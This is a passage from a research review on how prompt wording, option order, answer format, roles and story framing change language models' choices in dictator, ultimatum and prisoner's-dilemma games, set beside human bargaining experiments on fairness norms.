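The method for scoring the answers also has a weakness. Each model replied in free text, then converted its own reply into numbers for what it had kept and given. A model that confused the two amounts when converting would look more generous or more selfish than it was. Using one judge to convert the replies of all eight models, and checking a sample by hand, would make the comparison more reliable.

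### The instructions above the conversation

The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. Among the long ones, DeepSeek's made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama much more generous, and Grok's did the same to Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's had no significant effect on any model.

This is partly a main effect of framing, but the size of the shift also depended on the model. The paper is not entirely consistent about which models were stable. It lists DeepSeek and Llama among those that a long prompt made more generous, but elsewhere describes DeepSeek as almost unchanging in every setting and Llama as largely unaffected by system prompts. DeepSeek is therefore best described as stable compared with Gemini or Grok.

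Companies use long prompts like these to set up general-purpose chatbots, not to tell them how to divide money. Two companies could deploy the same model with different system prompts and get different splits, even though neither intended to influence its agent's fairness norms.

### Order within a conversation

What came earlier in the same conversation can also affect a model. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025), in *Homo-silicus*, found a strong effect of this kind when they used language models to repeat an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) on cooperation rather than splits. In the original, 162 Japanese students played 30 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for stakes of 100, 200 or 400 yen. Each player could keep the stake or send it to the other player, who would receive double. The students cooperated less as the stake rose.

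Polachek and colleagues had each model play three games in one conversation, one at each stake, each time against a new partner and without learning the result. They used four orders: 100-200-400, 400-200-100, 200-400-100 and 100-400-200. They also wrote two versions of the instructions, one more narrative and one that spoke of "Strategy A" and "Strategy B", and collected about 400 conversations per model with each. These are the percentages of valid answers that chose to cooperate:

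| Model | First wording: 100 yen | 200 | 400 | Second wording: 100 yen | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 60 | 64 | 49 | 80 | 47 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57 | 60 | 65 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first wording, GPT-3.5 and Gemini seem to cooperate slightly more as the stake rises, whereas the students cooperated less. But whether a game came first, second or third mattered much more. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 75 to 85% of first games and 20 to 30% of third games, in all four orders. GPT-4 and Gemini also cooperated most in the first game and least in the third. An experimenter who used only the rising order would therefore have seen cooperation fall with the stake, as it does in people, while using only the falling order would have given the opposite result.

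Averaging over the four orders doesn't entirely solve the problem. The 100-yen game came first twice and last twice, but never in the middle. The other two games each came first once, last once and in the middle twice. Suppose a model ignores the stake and cooperates 80% of the time in the first game, 70% in the second and 25% in the third. Its average at 100 yen would be

(80 + 80 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 52.5%,

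and at 200 or 400 yen it would be

(80 + 70 + 70 + 25) / 4 = 61.25%.

GPT-3.5's actual rates were 53, 60 and 64%. The 70% is a guess, but the example shows that most of the apparent effect of the stake could come from the order. Polachek and colleagues also warn that combining the sequences can produce such a trend.

DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. Its answers did not differ significantly between the rising and falling orders, though it cooperated slightly more in the two mixed orders (7.6%) than in the rising and falling ones (4%). The wording did affect both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, which cooperated occasionally under the first version of the instructions and never under the second.

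### Order and labels within one prompt

In both wordings, the model had to answer "A" to send the money and "B" to keep it. Polachek and colleagues never swapped the letters, so a model with a liking for "A", or for whichever option comes first, would have looked more cooperative than it was. (This can't have decided the matter for GPT-4 and DeepSeek, which nearly always answered "B".)

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) separately measured bias toward an option's position and bias toward its label. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They swapped the sets and the labels independently, so an unbiased model would choose each position and each label half the time. GPT-4 chose the option listed first 63% of the time and chose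 "B" over "C" 74% of the time.

Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the label bias but strengthened the order bias. GPT-4 chose the first option 54% of the time with letters and 73% with symbols. Telling it that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 also had both biases, but the same message made it favour the second option instead of the first.

These were judgements of similarity by older models, so the percentages may not apply to judgements of fairness. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found order effects in a task much closer to bargaining. They gave four models a table showing how much each of two or three people valued several goods, and asked for the fairest allocation. The models were dividing goods among other people, so their answers are not demands, but they are some evidence of the models'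 fairness norms.

In one problem, 77% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers gave the three people shares worth 47, 48 and 43 to them. This allocation is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share. When Hosseini and Khanna listed the same people in a different order, Claude chose it 73 percentage points less often. Llama and Gemini also changed their most common answer in several of the reordered problems. GPT-4o's most common answer never changed, although it became about 20 percentage points more common in three of the six reordered versions.

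A person's place in a table is no reason to give them more or less. The models may have no settled view of which allocation is fairest, or they may have one but look for that allocation using a method that depends on the order. Hosseini and Khanna favour something like the second explanation for many of the models' errors. The reasoning the models give suggests that they often hand out the goods one at a time to whoever values them highly, which can easily produce a different allocation if the goods or people are listed in a different order.

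### When the form of the answer changes the principle

Hosseini and Khanna normally let the model answer freely and then asked it to restate its answer as JSON, a structured format that programs can read. When they asked for JSON straight away, the most common allocation changed in 3 of 10 problems for GPT-4o, 5 for Llama, 6 for Gemini and 7 for Claude. The structured answers were more uniform, but no more robust. In one problem, Gemini gave the same allocation 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times when the goods were listed in a different order. Repeating the prompt in the original order alone would have made the model look consistent.

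The difference was even more striking when the models could choose from a list of allocations instead of proposing their own. In one problem the candidates included these two:

| Allocation | Value to person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Envy-free | 48 | 60 | 52 |

When they had to propose an allocation, GPT-4o and Claude most often proposed the second one (43% and 57% of their answers), which is better for all three people than the equal allocation. GPT-4o proposed the equal allocation once in 100 attempts, and Claude never did. But when they chose from a list that contained both, each model picked the equal allocation more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama almost never chose equal allocations from the lists.

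An analyst who asked Claude to propose an allocation could conclude that it accepts inequality when everyone gains, while one who asked it to choose from a list could conclude that it insists on equality even when that leaves everyone with less. Proposing an exactly equal allocation is harder, because the model has to search for it rather than recognise it on a list. That could explain why the models rarely propose one, but not why they pass over their own usual proposal when it is also on the list.

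The form of the answer also matters in games about money. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four models in five roles, including dictator, ultimatum proposer and ultimatum responder. They compared open answers with a choice among 21 options. The average decision differed significantly between the two formats in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role.

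Some of that change may be an artefact of the options. As a responder with open answers, GPT-4o said in all 100 trials that it would accept as little as $1. The options ran from $0 to $100 in steps of $5, so $1 wasn't available. The count of 11 also measures only how often the format had a detectable effect, not the size of the effect. As a dictator in the open format, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 every time.

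### Small rewordings in newer models

This sensitivity persists in more recent models. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a pool shared by four players. This is a choice about using a common resource rather than a split between two parties. The group would have done best if each player took about 11.5 tokens. A self-interested player who expected the others to be self-interested too would have taken about 18.

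Montero-Porras and colleagues gave each model a prompt with a number already filled in and a sentence saying that the model could change it. They worded that sentence in four ways. The table shows the probability, in percent, that each model took exactly 26 tokens when 26 was filled in. They chose 26 because no theory recommends it.

| Model | "Pre-selected", can change | "Pre-filled", keep or choose another | "Shown by default", select any | "The system suggests" |
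|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 88 | 50 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90 | 99 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 33 | 86 | 71 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 62 | 99 | 49 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 27 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A suggestion from "the system" could reasonably carry some authority, so the last column isn't a pure test of wording. But the first two sentences mean practically the same thing, and GPT-5.4 went from 27% to 88% between them. Llama ignored the number 26 in every wording, but when the number was 18, Llama followed it 99% of the time with the first sentence and never with the third. Prefilled numbers generally had less influence when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30. Montero-Porras and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT models, and reasoning might weaken the effect.

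Even the layout of a prompt can affect the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told models playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and wrote this instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of the layouts, while the same change in layout changed another leading model's rate by 1 point. This is a model-by-frame interaction, so the two models' relative cooperativeness depends on a formatting choice that most researchers wouldn't think to report.

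Some tests find stability. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a small pilot with GPT-4o in the ultimatum game, found that rewriting the system prompts hardly changed how often the players agreed or how many turns they took. The prompts told the proposer to be greedy, though, so rewording them had less room to change the results. The steady 50/50 splits from DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-4o as dictators may have a similar explanation, since half is the obvious answer in a symmetric game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were much less steady in Hosseini and Khanna's problems, where several allocations were defensible. Stability in a simple symmetric game is therefore weak evidence of stability in asymmetric ones.

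### What the usual controls leave out

The simplest standard way to keep earlier games from influencing later ones is to start a new conversation for every answer. For tasks with many questions, Wang and colleagues instead recommend asking them one after another in the same conversation, as experimenters do with people. Two smaller models made less consistent choices when they had to answer 25 questions in a single message instead of one at a time. But GPT-3.5's cooperation collapsed between the first game and the third when the games were played one after another in the same conversation. Starting a new conversation each time avoids that problem, though it reveals little about how an agent behaves in the middle of a long negotiation.

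The second control is to randomise the order of the options and, separately, their labels. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study of 43 models that found a preference for "A" even with the options in random order. If the fair option always has the same label, each model's bias toward that label adds a fixed amount to its score, and two models with the same norm can appear to have different norms.

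Full randomisation removes such biases from the average. When Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 versions of their prompt, the bias disappeared, although some individual versions had produced the same choice 100% of the time. But the average may not describe the model's behaviour under any single prompt. A model that claims $40 with one order of options and $60 with the other claims $50 on average, which looks like a norm of equal division even though the model never claims $50. Evaluators need to report the spread between versions alongside the average.

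Paraphrases have a similar limit. Running one prompt 100 times shows how much the answer varies by chance under that wording, but not how it would change under another. Ten paraphrases are better, but they are a small sample of the ways a user might describe a deal, and one team's ten versions may resemble each other more than they resemble what users write. Einwiller and colleagues wrote their paraphrases by hand because they doubted a language model's rewrites would stay neutral.

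Open answers avoid option bias, but someone has to convert the text into numbers, and errors in that step can look like differences in generosity. A study that holds the system prompt fixed measures the model only under that prompt. In a real negotiation, each agent has a single prompt, which its user and developer wrote without counterbalancing, so any bias in the prompt directly affects what the agent demands.

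## Do they change with the story and the role the model is given?

An agent that bargains for someone has a role, such as seller or adviser, and its prompt usually includes a story about who owns what and who is on the other side. Some models switch from offering an even split to offering nothing when the role or the story changes. But changing the story, unlike reordering the options, can introduce facts that matter to fairness, so the retold problem in each of these experiments may not be equivalent to the original.

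### Playing Player A or advising Player A

Cook and colleagues gave ten open-weight models a dictator game in three wordings. In their version, the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot and so has no reason to fear refusal. The first wording makes the user the recipient, with a pot to be divided "between us". The second describes a bargaining game between Player A and Player B, with the model as Player A. The third describes the same game, but the model's task is to help Player A choose.

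Adding up the coefficients of their regressions gives the typical offer in each wording, as a percentage of the pot (ignoring the pot's size, and for prompts that don't ask for reasons):

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
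| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models advise Player A to give away almost nothing, but give about half when they are Player A themselves, a shift of 43 to 46 points. OLMo 2 and the oldest Mistral stay near an even split throughout.

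However, the large shifts may come from a stated goal rather than from the role. The adviser's prompt includes a reminder that Player A wants "the highest possible number of points", and the other two prompts don't state a goal. A model that simply follows the adviser's prompt should therefore recommend zero. Adding the reminder to Player A's prompt, or removing it from the adviser's, would show how much of the shift comes from the role.

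The other two columns make a cleaner comparison because neither prompt states a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 gives 44% to Player B but 16% to the user, while Maverick gives almost nothing to Player B and 20% to the user. If models were generous mainly to please the user, Mistral should give more to the user than to Player B. But the prompts differ in more than the recipient, since only one calls the situation a bargaining game.

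Cook and colleagues also had models play 60 invented characters, such as a secretary from Dallas. The choice of character explained 65% of the variation in Gemma's offers, but less than 6% for each of the six other models. Gemma offers nothing without a character, but often offered something when playing one. Its offers also changed by about 18 points depending on whether the character's description was in the system prompt or the user's message. The other models mostly kept their preference for near-equal splits and changed how they justified it. For example, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% as an accountant and explained this as a matter of professional balance.

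### A formula for aversion to inequality

To summarise the dictators' behaviour, Cook and colleagues fitted a version of a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. If the dictator offers the share p, the value of the offer to the dictator is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term, 1 − p, is the share the dictator keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than the other player gets. It grows with the gap between the two shares, 1 − 2p, and disappears once the offer reaches half. Cook and colleagues call its weight, α, greed aversion. The third term is a penalty for keeping less than the other player gets, and they call its weight, β, envy aversion. A purely selfish dictator has α = β = 0.

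Suppose α is 1.5. Keeping everything is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and an even split is worth 0.5, so the dictator shares. If α is 0.2, keeping everything is worth 0.8, so the dictator doesn't share. Below an even split, each extra point offered takes one point from the dictator but narrows the gap by two, so v(p) rises with the offer if α is above ½ and falls if it is below. Offering 30% is therefore never the single best choice.

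Only a random term can produce in-between offers. Cook and colleagues let the dictator choose among offers in steps of a tenth, picking each offer p with probability proportional to exp(v(p)/λ). When λ is small, the dictator nearly always picks the offer with the highest v(p).

Their table gives the estimates as logarithms. Converted back, α is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Maverick. They couldn't estimate Gemma's parameters because its offers never varied. For people, they cite averages of about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β, and they conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

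The fitted formula describes some wordings much better than others. For Mistral Small 3.1, the estimates are α = 1.5, β = 2.1 and λ = 0.29. These values predict an exactly even split a little under half the time and an offer of zero in only 1 or 2% of answers. Yet the same model recommends offering almost nothing when it advises Player A. The two results may be consistent, because an adviser can put a client's goal ahead of its own view of fairness, but an α estimated from one role poorly predicts the model's behavior in another. The prediction for even splits also suggests that λ matters more than Cook and colleagues imply by calling it "quite small".

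### The dictator game as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. They kept the payoffs and replaced the players and the pot with a foreign exchange trader who holds a position in euros and dollars. The trader can offer to sell the position to an institutional buyer at a discount, and the model has to choose the discount. The parts correspond like this:

| | Dictator game | Currency trade |
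|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | A pot that two players must divide | A position that the trader already holds |
| Meaning of p | Share offered to Player B | Discount on the market price |
| The other side accepts | A gets 1 − p, B gets p | The trader gets 1 − p of the value, the buyer gains p |
| The other side refuses | A gets everything | The trader sells at the market price and gets everything |
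| Meaning of p = 0 | B gets nothing | A sale at the market price |

Both Llama 4 models chose zero in the currency trade and in a more everyday version of it, in which someone back from Japan sells leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance.

The two problems are the same in terms of money, since in both the first player earns the most by choosing zero and can transfer any share of the total to the other. But they differ in three ways that bear on fairness. The trader already owns the position, while nobody owns the pot before the game. Player B is an equal party to the division, but the buyer is an institution with no evident claim to a gift. And the buyer still gets currency worth what it pays when the discount is zero, so a zero discount is not a refusal to share.

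So a model could offer half in the dictator game and zero in the trade while following a single norm, under which people split windfalls equally and sell their property at the market price. The drop to zero is therefore weak evidence that the model's fairness is superficial. A better test would keep the trading vocabulary but make the money a windfall, such as a bonus that a bank tells two traders to divide. If the models still offered nothing, the vocabulary would be the likely cause.

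Cook and colleagues attribute the shift to greater social distance and anonymity, which make people less generous in experiments. One of their comparisons doesn't support this explanation. Changing the yen buyer from a best friend to an acquaintance made no detectable difference to any of the five models in the regression, with estimates between −2 and +2 points.

The disguises don't always make models more selfish. Phi 4 proposed a discount of about 53% on the yen, nearly the same as its usual offer as a dictator. Gemma went from offering nothing to offering about 12 or 13% in two stories about a landlord who can reduce a tenant's rent, though in one of them the tenant asks the model to predict the landlord's offer rather than choose it. Cook and colleagues say the disguises took substantial trial and error, so the effect on the Llama models is probably larger than a typical retelling would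 produce.

Some evidence suggests that the models treat the two stories alike internally. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for the currency-trading story that differed only in whether they called the model fair or rationally optimising, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it played the original dictator game. Depending on its sign, the added difference pushed offers towards zero or towards half, and at extreme strengths it made even Gemma share. So a difference found in the trading story controls generosity in the plain game, although this doesn't prove that the story itself affects offers through that difference.

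### Do the models recognise the game?

Another possibility is that a disguise works by keeping the model from recognizing the game. Language models were trained on many texts about the dictator and ultimatum games, and might reproduce published findings instead of deciding what to offer. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons in the plain version, models often referred to this research. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that offers of 40 to 50% are commonly accepted.

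That is a finding about the ultimatum game. In Cook and colleagues' game, a refusal leaves the dictator with everything, so a selfish player has no reason to care whether the recipient would accept. Gemma made a similar mistake when it defended its low offer as a bet that the recipient would take something over nothing. These models do seem to have recalled the literature on the ultimatum game, but they applied it to a different game.

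The evidence that the disguise prevents such recall is weaker. Cook and colleagues read the models' reasoning and report that the disguise seems to steer the models away from the literature, but they give no counts and don't try to separate the models' knowledge from their preferences. The currency story also changes who owns the money, so we can't tell from the offers alone which change mattered.

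Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the surface of a prisoner's dilemma a step at a time, which makes recognition easier to isolate. Four models played copies of themselves for 50 rounds and answered without reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated:

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
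|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, with its equilibrium stated | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Without the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral task without the game's name | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, each payoff x changed to 2x + 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| "Circle" and "Square" for "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models kept cooperating when the game no longer had its familiar name or payoffs. They stopped cooperating reliably only when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time, so much of their apparent cooperativeness was a response to the word "Cooperate".

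Unlike the other three, the smallest model nearly always defected in the named game but often cooperated when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task. Its answers to the neutral version varied a lot between runs, however. An analyst who saw only the named game would have called it the only strategic player of the four.

These results are about cooperation and come from older models, but the method would suit the dictator game well. Researchers could change words such as "pot", "offer" and "Player A" while keeping the money unowned. This would test for recognition of the game without giving the model a new reason to keep the money.

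### One dilemma in thousands of stories

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) combined four games with five story settings, including a meeting of chief executives, a diplomatic summit and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. The setting mattered more than the payoffs for GPT-3.5, while the payoffs mattered more for GPT-4 and, by a smaller margin, for Llama 2.

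GPT-4 nevertheless cooperated every time in the story about friends, whichever game it was playing. But the friends were also told to choose what was best for their friendship and their values, while the chief executives were told to seek the largest profit for their firms. GPT-4 therefore cooperated more in the story about friends at least partly because it was following instructions.

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, replaced the handful of fixed settings with stories written by a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Every story was based on the same prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The stories were supposed to leave out these payoffs. They covered ten topics, from sport to fifth-century politics, in a real or an imaginary world, between allies, enemies or neutral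 parties. There were 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations, or 6,000 in total.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B received every story twice, once with cooperation as option A and once as option B. The prompt told them to consider only the situation described, not future dealings. Swapping the options changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, so results from only one order would have been misleading here too.

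The models cooperated more with allies. GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies, 61% with neutral parties and 44% with enemies. Cooperation also varied with the story's topic. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century world politics, but in only 26% of those about sport.

Setting a story in an imaginary world instead of the real one can change how often models cooperate, even though GPT-4o's average was 59% in both. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one, and the other two models showed similar drops. There are 30 such pairs of real and imaginary settings, so a 61-point fall in one of them lowers the average by only 2 points.

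The three models often made different choices in the same story. Robinson and Burden measured their agreement at 0.514 using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a moderate level. All three made the same choice in 88% of stories about allies in twenty-first-century politics, but in only 43% when the setting was the twentieth century. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. A test that used only those twenty-first-century stories would have made the models look nearly interchangeable.

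Much of the variation is predictable. Robinson and Burden trained a classifier to predict each decision from the topic, the world, the relationship and the order of the options. It was right 74% of the time for Llama, 71% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4o, compared with about 52, 55 and 59% for always guessing each model's more common choice. A classifier that used the story's text did somewhat better, reaching 82% for Llama. That gain may be partly artificial, because each story appears twice and a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

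Predictability shows that the setting has a systematic effect, but not that the models apply a principle to it. A model that always cooperated in stories containing the word "summit" would also be perfectly predictable. The effect persisted even when models recognised the game. Depending on the model, between 16.5% and 70.5% of the justifications mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma, and decisions varied about as much in those cases.

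The stories probably don't all preserve the payoffs. One about Apple and Google reproduces them exactly and includes the numbers. In another, the Eastern Roman emperor Theodosius II must choose between a strong military and the economy while the Persian king makes the same choice. Both empires get "moderate growth" whether both arm or both invest, so there is nothing to gain from cooperating. In a third, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden consider endorsing a candidate in the American election. The story includes no benefit to New Zealand's Jacinda Ardern from staying neutral while her Swedish counterpart endorses someone, so she has no temptation to defect.

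A model may also choose an option for reasons that the payoffs leave out. It might keep Ardern neutral because a prime minister shouldn't interfere in a foreign election, and the scoring would presumably count that as defection. The fall from 98% to 37% has the same problem, because the real and imaginary settings used different stories, which may also have differed in their incentives. Researchers could ask independent readers to rank the four outcomes in each story, drop the stories where the ranking doesn't match the game, and see how much of the effect remains.

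### Later tests on newer models

Stories and roles still change decisions in newer models. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the largest recent test, covering 82 models from 11 families. It uses a life-or-death vote rather than a division of money. Each participant chooses A or B. Everyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B.

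Wang and Zhang described the vote in two ways. The individual version states that you will survive if you choose A, and that you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people do the same. The group version states that if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the individual version and 68.8% of answers to the group version.

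The two versions give the same outcomes except when the vote is exactly tied, which the group version leaves open. The individual version states outright that A is safe, while the group version instead mentions everyone surviving. The group version could therefore lead a model to expect more people to choose B, and so to see B as less dangerous. The wording would then have changed the model's guess about others rather than its values. The same could happen in a demand game, where claims also depend on guesses about others.

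The shift varied widely between model families. Mistral's three models went from never choosing B under the individual wording to always choosing it under the group wording. Claude models never chose B under the individual wording but chose it in every valid answer under the group wording. DeepSeek's three models only moved from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shift was also smaller in answers with visible reasoning (from 0.3% to 25%) than in those without (from 5% to 81%). This comparison is exploratory, and models that show their reasoning may differ from the rest in other ways.

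Some retellings change little, at least for some models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) ran a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and then presented it as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens in the original and 94% in the new version, but it had little room to rise. With OpenAI's o1-mini, the proportion of free riders fell from 69% to 46%, though the model still contributed much less than Llama.

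Recent evidence on actual splits is scarcer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports dictator games with pots of $5 to $15, played by the same models in a neutral condition and after the experimenters had induced sadness. Models that reason before answering gave more in the sadness condition, under both methods of inducing the emotion. The effects in other models were weaker and less consistent. Unlike the currency trade, inducing sadness doesn't change who owns the money or the recipient's claim to it.

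## When is a norm that varies with context still a principle?

A person who splits a restaurant bill equally with friends but pays a plumber's invoice in full hasn't changed principles in between. The same could be true of a language model that offers half of a pot in one prompt and nothing in another. Suppose a model claims $50 of $100 under one description of a bargain and $60 under another. There are several possible explanations:

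- The model's answers vary at random, and the two samples happened to differ.
- The model follows a stable rule that depends on context, and the two descriptions differ in a way that matters to the rule.
- The model has the same view of a fair split in both cases, but expects the other side to behave differently.
- The model's view of what is fair favours whichever side it is on.

Most of the evidence that helps to separate these explanations comes from experiments on people.

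Repeating each prompt is usually enough to rule out chance. Suppose a model's claims under a single prompt have a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten answers per prompt, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/10), or about 6.7 points, so a 10-point shift could easily be due to chance. With 100 answers per prompt, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and a shift of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

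Most of the shifts that Araujo and Uhlig found weren't due to chance, since the amount and the pairing together predicted nearly all the variation in offers from four of their six models. But a predictable shift doesn't necessarily reflect a principle. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and even if it did so every time, it wouldn't be applying a view about fairness.

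### Morally loaded words

Some of the best evidence that people follow a stable rule across different wordings comes from Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*. They gave 567 people an all-or-nothing dictator game, in which the dictator either kept 50 cents or let the other participant have it. The instructions differed only in the word for the two actions. Some dictators chose between "steal" and "don't steal", others between "donate" and "don't donate", and so on. The table shows how many gave the money up. (The middle four figures follow from the paper's regression coefficients.)

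| Name of the selfish option | Gave up the money |
|---|---|
| Steal | 29.5% |
| Take | about 15% |
| Demand | about 15% |
| Don't donate | about 12% |
| Don't give | about 9% |
| Don't boost | 5.0% |

Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 other people to rate each action from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". For each wording, they subtracted the rating of the selfish action from that of the generous one. With ratings scaled from −1 to 1, each extra point of difference multiplied the odds of giving by about nine, and this coefficient fitted all six wordings. The raters made no choices about money, so they weren't excusing their own behavior. The result fits a simple rule of giving up the money when keeping it seems wrong enough to outweigh 50 cents.

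However, "steal" is the only wording that differs significantly from all the others, so much of the fit depends on one word. The instructions also say that 50 cents are available without saying whose they are. A dictator who takes "steal" as a hint that the money belongs to the other participant can give it up out of ordinary respect for property. For a dictator who doesn't, the two actions stay the same whatever the wording, so the word changes the moral judgement without changing anything that judgement should depend on. Even if moral judgements explain the choices, they may not respond to anything relevant.

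Experiments that change the starting ownership have had less consistent results. In the "take" version of the dictator game, some or all of the money starts with the recipient. Capraro and Vanzo cite two studies in which dictators were more generous in this version, and five that didn't replicate the effect. If people were mainly responding to entitlement, changing who starts with the money should affect their choices more reliably than using a loaded word. But money that an experimenter assigned a minute earlier may not create much of an entitlement.

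People can also exploit this sensitivity to wording. In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2021) let 332 recipients choose which of the six wordings the dictator would see, and they picked "steal" more often than the one in six expected by chance. In follow-up studies, recipients who picked "steal" were more likely to expect the money than those who picked "boost", and recipients picked "steal" more often than dictators did. If an agent responds to such words, the other side can lower the agent's demands without offering a reason. This is a practical argument against treating the response as a norm, even if it is predictable.

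### Equal chances or equal money

The unit people bargain in can change the fair split for a better reason. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, had pairs of players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, and both players got nothing if they failed to agree. In one game, the prize was $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other.

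In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the size of the prizes shouldn't affect how players split the tickets. Each player either wins the prize or gets nothing. If these outcomes have the values 1 and 0, a share p of the tickets is worth p to its holder, whatever the prize. The Nash product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the theory predicts an equal split.

Players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other, or roughly 67 to 33. The typical agreement was therefore between an equal split of the tickets and the 75 to 25 split that would have given both players equal expected winnings of about 94 cents.

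Information about other units had less effect. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a follow-up in which the prizes were chips with a cash value. Players who knew how many chips the other stood to win, but not what the chips were worth, still divided the tickets about equally. The split moved towards equal winnings only when they also knew the cash value. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture notes, summarises the pattern as a hierarchy of norms in which players equalised money if they could, failing that lottery tickets, and failing that chips.

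In a later experiment, Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, had players divide the chips themselves. When chips were worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other, and both knew it, the player with the 1-cent chips got 42 more chips on average. When the values were equal, or each player knew only their own, the average difference was between 1 and 3 chips. They also describe an earlier study by Nydegger and Owen, in which ten pairs met face to face to divide 60 chips. Each chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs split the chips 40 to 20, so each player got 40 cents.

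Unequal prizes can thus create a disagreement between two people who both believe in equality. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, studied this with prizes of $20 and $5:

| Norm | Tickets for the $20 player | Tickets for the $5 player | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tickets | 50 | 50 | $10.00 and $2.50 |
| Equal expected money | 20 | 80 | $4.00 and $4.00 |

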